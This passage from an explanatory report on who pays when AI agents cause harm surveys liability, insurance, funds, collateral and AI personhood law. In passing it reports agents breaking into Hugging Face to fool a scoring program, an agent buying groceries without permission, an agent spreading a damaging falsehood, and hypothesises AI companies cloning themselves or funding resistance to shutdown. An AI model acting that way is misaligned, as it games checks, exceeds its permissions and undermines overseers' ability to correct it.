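Abungu would make negligence claims easier to bring, but he doubts that anyone will accept strict liability without proof that the risk is very high. He also asks whether firms would need unusually large price increases to protect themselves from bankruptcy. For everyday accidents, they probably wouldn't, because a firm with thousands of customers can spread the cost among them by raising its price by roughly the expected harm per customer. A rare disaster is different, because one claim could exceed everything the firm has ever charged.

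Under strict liability, careful and careless firms both pay in full after an accident, but the careful firm pays less over time because it has fewer accidents. In the example, precautions save a solvent deployer 15 in expected damages. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to invest in precautions that a court would never have thought to require. It is harder to defend morally, because a company that did everything right may resent paying as much as one that ignored its own alarms. Punitive damages for the second company would be a sensible way to mark the difference.

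Small and open developers worry, more practically, about surviving an expensive claim. A large company could, but a student who publishes a model's weights could not, and has no control over who downloads them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, tries to meet this objection in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause such harm. It would exempt universities, start-ups, deployers and ordinary users.

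The bill would not exempt everyone who releases weights. A frontier developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that resulted, even if someone else had modified the model. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers pay instead.

These limits protect small firms, but they leave out nearly everyone whom AI agents have harmed so far. The attack on Scott Shambaugh, for example, killed nobody. A threshold based on computing power may also go out of date as developers learn to train dangerous models with less of it. And if a more general law exempted small firms, large ones could put their riskiest agents into small subsidiaries.

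*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a middle course between negligence and strict liability, in which part of the burden of proof shifts to the developer. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices, and that this had caused the injury, a court would presume that the developer was liable. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had complied or, where no standards existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Haykel's reason is partly economic: developers control the design, training and safety measures, so they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. The presumption would help victims who can't find out what happened inside a company, but it would not help Hana if all three firms could prove that they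 had been careful.

### Can lawsuits replace new rules?

The Trump administration also wants developers to pay for harm, but it presents this as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. He has also said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

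The administration has a reasonable point. Officials have to write rules before they know what agents will do, while a court can look at what an agent actually did. Developers know far more about their own systems than any official, and the threat of paying large damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

Bessent wants creators to be liable for whatever they build, but existing American law does not impose that liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful companies must be, and that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product laws are strong enough. Calo, the law professor who thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.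 That would be useful, but the broader liability Bessent wants would require Congress or the states to pass new laws.

The AI critic Gary Marcus accepts the case for liability but rejects the conclusion that regulation is unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation. That goes too far, because Air Canada's customer got his money without any AI-specific rules. But regulation does make liability work better. According to Lawfare, courts often treat a defendant's violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A rule requiring companies to isolate hacking tests, for example, would spare a victim from proving that isolation was reasonable.

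Liability also does not restrain a firm that cannot pay, so a government that relied on liability would still need a rule to ensure that firms can pay damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Legislatures often deal with defendants who can't pay by requiring them to carry insurance. If the deployer in the example had to insure against the full 150, an insurer would charge a careful deployer the expected harm of 15 plus, say, 1 for its own costs. The deployer would then expect 12 − 2 − 16 = −6, and would switch the agent off even though it owned only 3. But the insurer must be able to tell careful deployers from careless ones, because if it charged them all the same, taking precautions wouldn't lower a deployer's premium.

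Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If agents had similar insurance, Hana could collect her £100,000 without waiting for experts to decide whose agent had made the decisive mistake.

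In 2026 the insurance market moved partly in the opposite direction. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for professional and directors' liability policies.

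Standard American business policies cover claims that the policyholder disparaged someone else's goods, and Ruth would say Maria's agent disparaged hers. If Maria had such a policy, her insurer might pay any damages Ruth won, but it probably wouldn't if the policy included Verisk's exclusion.

Specialist insurers offer some cover. Armilla, a company that tests AI systems, launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. It covers legal claims from customers and other third parties when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for instance because its accuracy has fallen since Armilla assessed it. The policy is more useful for a chatbot that deteriorates than for a purchasing agent that works as well as ever but tells one damaging lie. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, combines its cover with a safety standard and tests, which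 is a promising way to distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Without reliable figures on how often agents harm strangers, they can only guess at a fair price. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week. If a government made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, it would have to provide the cover itself or, in effect, ban agents.

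### No-fault funds

Haykel calls no-fault compensation the "net". A fund pays victims without anyone having to decide who was to blame, and the money usually comes from a tax or levy on the activity that caused the harm. The United States, for example, taxes vaccines to compensate the few people they injure.

A fund could also help victims who never discover whose agent harmed them. British motor insurers pay for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could have paid Shambaugh while MJ Rathbun's operator was still anonymous.

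The fund would be open to fraud, though, because anyone with a bad review could blame an untraceable agent. The Bureau restricts claims for damage to property by unidentified vehicles for much the same reason, and financial losses like Ruth's would be even harder to check. A flat levy would also weaken deterrence, because careful and careless deployers would pay the same. The fund could charge more for agents with bad records or dangerous permissions, but it would then need the information that insurers lack.

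### Immunity in exchange for safety

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits if the developers took safety measures, an approach Haykel calls the "carrot". A Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that private organisations audit developers and certify those that controlled serious risks. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposed immunity for developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems, if the developers published detailed information about those systems. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals offer protection to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

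Haykel finds serious weaknesses in these schemes. The private auditors under SB 813 would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could become obsolete within weeks as models improved, and California's Attorney General might lack the expertise to notice. The schemes are voluntary, so the most dangerous developers could stay out. Haykel also points to Operator, an agent that OpenAI had considered safe enough for a limited release. It bought $31.43 worth of groceries without permission, despite safeguards designed to prevent that.

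A simpler problem with immunity is that it leaves a stranger with one fewer party to sue. If a certified agent scalded Tom, the certificate might bar his claim against the developer, leaving him only what the landlord could pay. Immunity would be much easier to defend if certified developers also had to contribute to a fund for people like him.

### Posted collateral

A deployer could also be required to set money aside before running an agent. American freight brokers, for instance, must maintain a $75,000 bond or trust fund to cover carriers they fail to pay. The timber market could require a deposit from anyone who lets an agent post on it. It could then pay Ruth from Maria's deposit if a court or arbitrator found that the post about beetles was false.

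The numerical example shows how large the deposit would have to be under strict liability. Let C be the total that victims can collect. Precautions cost 2 and reduce the chance of losing C by 10 percentage points, so the deployer will take them if C is above 20. The deployer will switch the agent off only if the expected loss of 0.1 × C exceeds the 10 it gains by running the agent carefully, so C has to be above 100. A deposit can therefore make a deployer careful even if it is much smaller than the whole harm.

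Victims would still bear the rest of a 150 loss, and the deposit would tie up money a small business might need for something else. A market could reduce that cost by asking for larger deposits only when agents had risky permissions. Maria would then need a small deposit to let her agent place orders and a larger one to let it write about other people's oak.

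## Could the agent itself be held liable?

A deposit posted for Maria's agent would still be Maria's money, but some scholars would let the agent own the money itself. If the agent had legal personality, it could hold a bank account and make contracts in its own name, and Ruth could sue it over the lie about her oak. She would not have to show that Maria was careless or that the agent resembled an employee. But the agent might own very little, and the law that allowed Ruth to sue it might also release Maria from liability.

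No court or legislature has yet gone this far. The law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

### What a company does for its owners

A legal person doesn't have to be human. A company, for example, owns its own property and owes its own debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a London boot maker sold his business to a company in which he held almost all the shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords held that he did not have to pay its creditors.

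Suppose Maria puts £5,000 into a company that runs the agent. If the agent costs Ruth £40,000, she can collect at most £5,000 from the company. She could still sue Maria for Maria's own carelessness, but would have to prove it. Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" (ignore the company and hold the people behind it liable), but they usually require some abuse of the company.

### The Roman peculium

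Roman slave owners had a similar protection. The law treated a slave as property, so he could own nothing, but his owner could give him a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*. If the slave failed to pay a merchant, the merchant could sue the owner, but normally only for up to the value of the fund. The owner lost this protection if he had ordered the deal or put the slave in charge of a business.

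*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a "digital peculium", in which an agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Owen, the sawmill owner who sells to Maria's agent, could then check the amount before sending any oak, and ask for payment in advance if it was too low.

Ruth never chose to deal with the agent, so she had no chance to check. Roman law had a different rule for victims like her: if a slave stole or damaged something, the owner had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. Handing over a copy of Maria's agent would be worthless to Ruth. To protect strangers, the fund would have to be based on the harm an agent could do, which may be far more than the value of its trades.

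### Agents without an owner

The case for legal personality is strongest when there is nobody else to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner has died. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes technology that would make such agents possible. They would keep cryptocurrency in their own wallets, sell services and buy computing power without using a human's bank account. Xu accepts that nobody could sue them, and would rely on automatically enforced contracts and on agents' need for a good reputation, neither of which would compensate a bystander.

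If an agent's owner died, the agent would normally pass to the owner's heirs like other property, or to the state if there were none. But heirs who had never heard of the agent would not have been careless, so a victim might have no claim against them. A living owner may also hide behind anonymous shell companies.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares these agents to ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or unknown, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or order its software shut down.

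Alexander and colleagues argue that suing a ship doesn't make it a person, but gives a court power over property whose owner is missing, and that the claim is really against the owner. American courts have heard cases against wine casks on this basis. If Alexander and colleagues are right, a legislature could let victims claim an agent's money without making the agent a person. That seems better, because victims would get the same money without raising the question of what other rights the agent should have.

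Either approach works only if a court can reach the money. A ship eventually has to enter a port, where a court can seize it, but cryptocurrency moves only when someone uses the right secret key. A court could order a hosting company to switch the agent off, which would prevent further harm but also end the income that might have paid the victim.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* therefore proposes making registration a condition of doing business. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. This check is promising because few companies can afford to train the best models, but an agent running on downloaded weights could avoid it. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator probably would not have registered the agent or set money aside for its victims.

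### Two kinds of legal person

People who argue about "AI personhood" often mean different things by it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional legal persons, such as companies, from non-fictional ones, such as human beings. The law creates a company, chooses its rights and can dissolve it, but it merely recognises a human being, whose basic rights don't depend on others' convenience. Alexander and colleagues argue that an entity cannot be upgraded from one status to the other.

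The distinction matters to victims because a court could dissolve a fictional person and take everything it owned. If an agent had the basic rights of a human being, shutting it down as a penalty might violate its right to life.

Alexander and colleagues think AI systems as of 2025 should remain objects, because treating them as persons would strain the law more. They say tort law may cope if legislators add rules designed for generative AI. For some future systems that closely resemble humans, they tentatively prefer non-fictional personhood. Their main concern is keeping the law consistent when, for example, people want to marry robots or leave them money. That question is much broader than who should pay for Ruth's lost orders, and only legal personality like a company's would help her much.

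### Would an agent care about losing money?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different argument for giving AI systems rights. They imagine powerful future systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Each side might attack because it expects the other to attack first. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, both sides could profit from trade and would have more to lose from a fight. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* applies this reasoning to accountability and argues that the threat of a penalty might deter an AI that has property a court can take away.

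This argument assumes an AI that wants to keep its property. Maria's agent is trying to buy oak, and a fine would matter to it only if paying made buying oak harder. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, so the threat of a fine probably would not have stopped them. The argument may work better for future systems with lasting goals of their own.

The agent's money would compensate Ruth even if the agent doesn't mind paying. But an insurance policy or a deposit in Maria's name would compensate Ruth equally well, without making the agent a legal person.

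Giving AI systems property could also make them harder to control. An agent with money to pay fines could also save, hire people and pay lawyers to oppose attempts to shut it down. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) discusses the dangers of "machine corporations" and calls personhood for today's leading AI systems "both unjustified and disastrous".

### A shield for owners

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against legal personality for AI in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could create it, but they worry that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue something that has no assets and that the law has no good way to punish.

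The International Tin Council case shows that when an entity is liable for its own debts, its members may not be. Governments set up the Council to stabilise the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that only the Council, which had its own legal personality, was liable for the debts. The creditors later settled for part of what they were owed.

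Supporters reply that the law could require each agent to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Claudio Zucca, an economist, doubts that minimum capital would be enough, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and an owner can divide a business among many of them (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose an owner has 100 agents and £1 million. If one company holds the money and runs all the agents, a victim who suffers £150,000 of harm from one agent can collect the full amount. If the owner instead gives each agent its own company with £10,000, the victim gets £10,000 and cannot claim the other £990,000. Requiring each company to hold at least £10,000 would change nothing, because each already does.

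Owners have long used ordinary companies this way. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Carlton had allegedly split his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that he was not personally liable merely because the company had too little money.

Zucca also warns that agents running on the same model can all fail at once. If a defect made each of the 100 agents do £150,000 of harm, the total would be £15 million, and the owner's £1 million would cover less than 7% of it, however the money was divided among the agents. The developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca says developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Making each agent a defendant would not increase that share.

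An agent that ran its own company might divide the business without its owner's help. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* anticipates this problem and suggests recording which agent created which, and putting new agents on probation if their owner has a bad record.

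Those measures would help, and a legislature could also combine the assets of all agents with the same owner. But they work only if the authorities know who the owner is, in which case the victim could usually sue the owner anyway. The fairest version of legal personality would let Ruth sue the agent and keep all her claims against Maria and the developer. Owners would find this version less attractive because they would have to set money aside without getting any protection in return.

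### What legislators have done

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In the same resolution, Parliament suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund, which is close to the shield that Bryson and her co-authors feared.

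More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that new liability rules should begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

Several American states have ruled out holding an AI agent itself liable by passing statutes that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah's statute, which AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) reproduces, took effect in May 2024. It bars courts and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and the ban covers both the rights and obligations of humans and those of other legal persons. Tennessee excluded AI from its definition of "person" in April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick.

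Other states have been slower. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A bill is pending in Ohio, but lawmakers will probably miss their December deadline for AI legislation, according to Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

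The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) says legislators are acting out of concern that companies might shift liability onto their software. It criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence. The Nonhuman Rights Project's court challenge to Utah's law was still pending in June.

These bans stop a company from arguing that its software should be the defendant, but they don't establish who must pay instead. In Utah, Ruth would still have to prove a claim against Maria or the developer.

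Two governments are considering the opposite approach. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, may create a kind of company that an AI agent could manage. The company would own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits, initially in a supervised trial (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). The proposal was still under consideration in November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In May, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to create a category for AI-operated businesses (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

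If Delaware passed its law, one of these companies could do business in Utah. Utah's courts may not recognise AI as a legal person, but the company could reply that it is the legal person and the AI only manages it. A state that wants to stop people from using AI to avoid liability would therefore also need rules on who may run a company and how much money it must have.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving agents legal duties without making them full legal persons. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey a broad set of laws even when their principals want them to break those laws. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their principals but willing to commit crimes for them. It also points out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal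 texts, whereas earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code.

Such a duty could prevent some of the worst harm. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and a law-following agent should have stopped there. The agent would have more trouble where the law is unclear. American judges have disagreed about whether a shopping agent may enter a store's website against the owner's wishes, so an agent could not be sure either. The duty also might not have protected Ruth, because an agent that believes its own invention about beetles doesn't know it is doing anything wrong.

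A duty to obey the law would not by itself compensate Ruth, because the agent would still have no money and a person or company would have to pay her. But the duty could remove one obstacle to suing Maria. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of English law, she cannot be vicariously liable for her agent, partly because software owes no duties and so cannot commit a wrong. If a statute gave agents the same duties as human assistants, a court could find that the agent had broken one. The statute would also have to require the deployer or developer to pay for the breach, since Maria's agent would still not be her employee.
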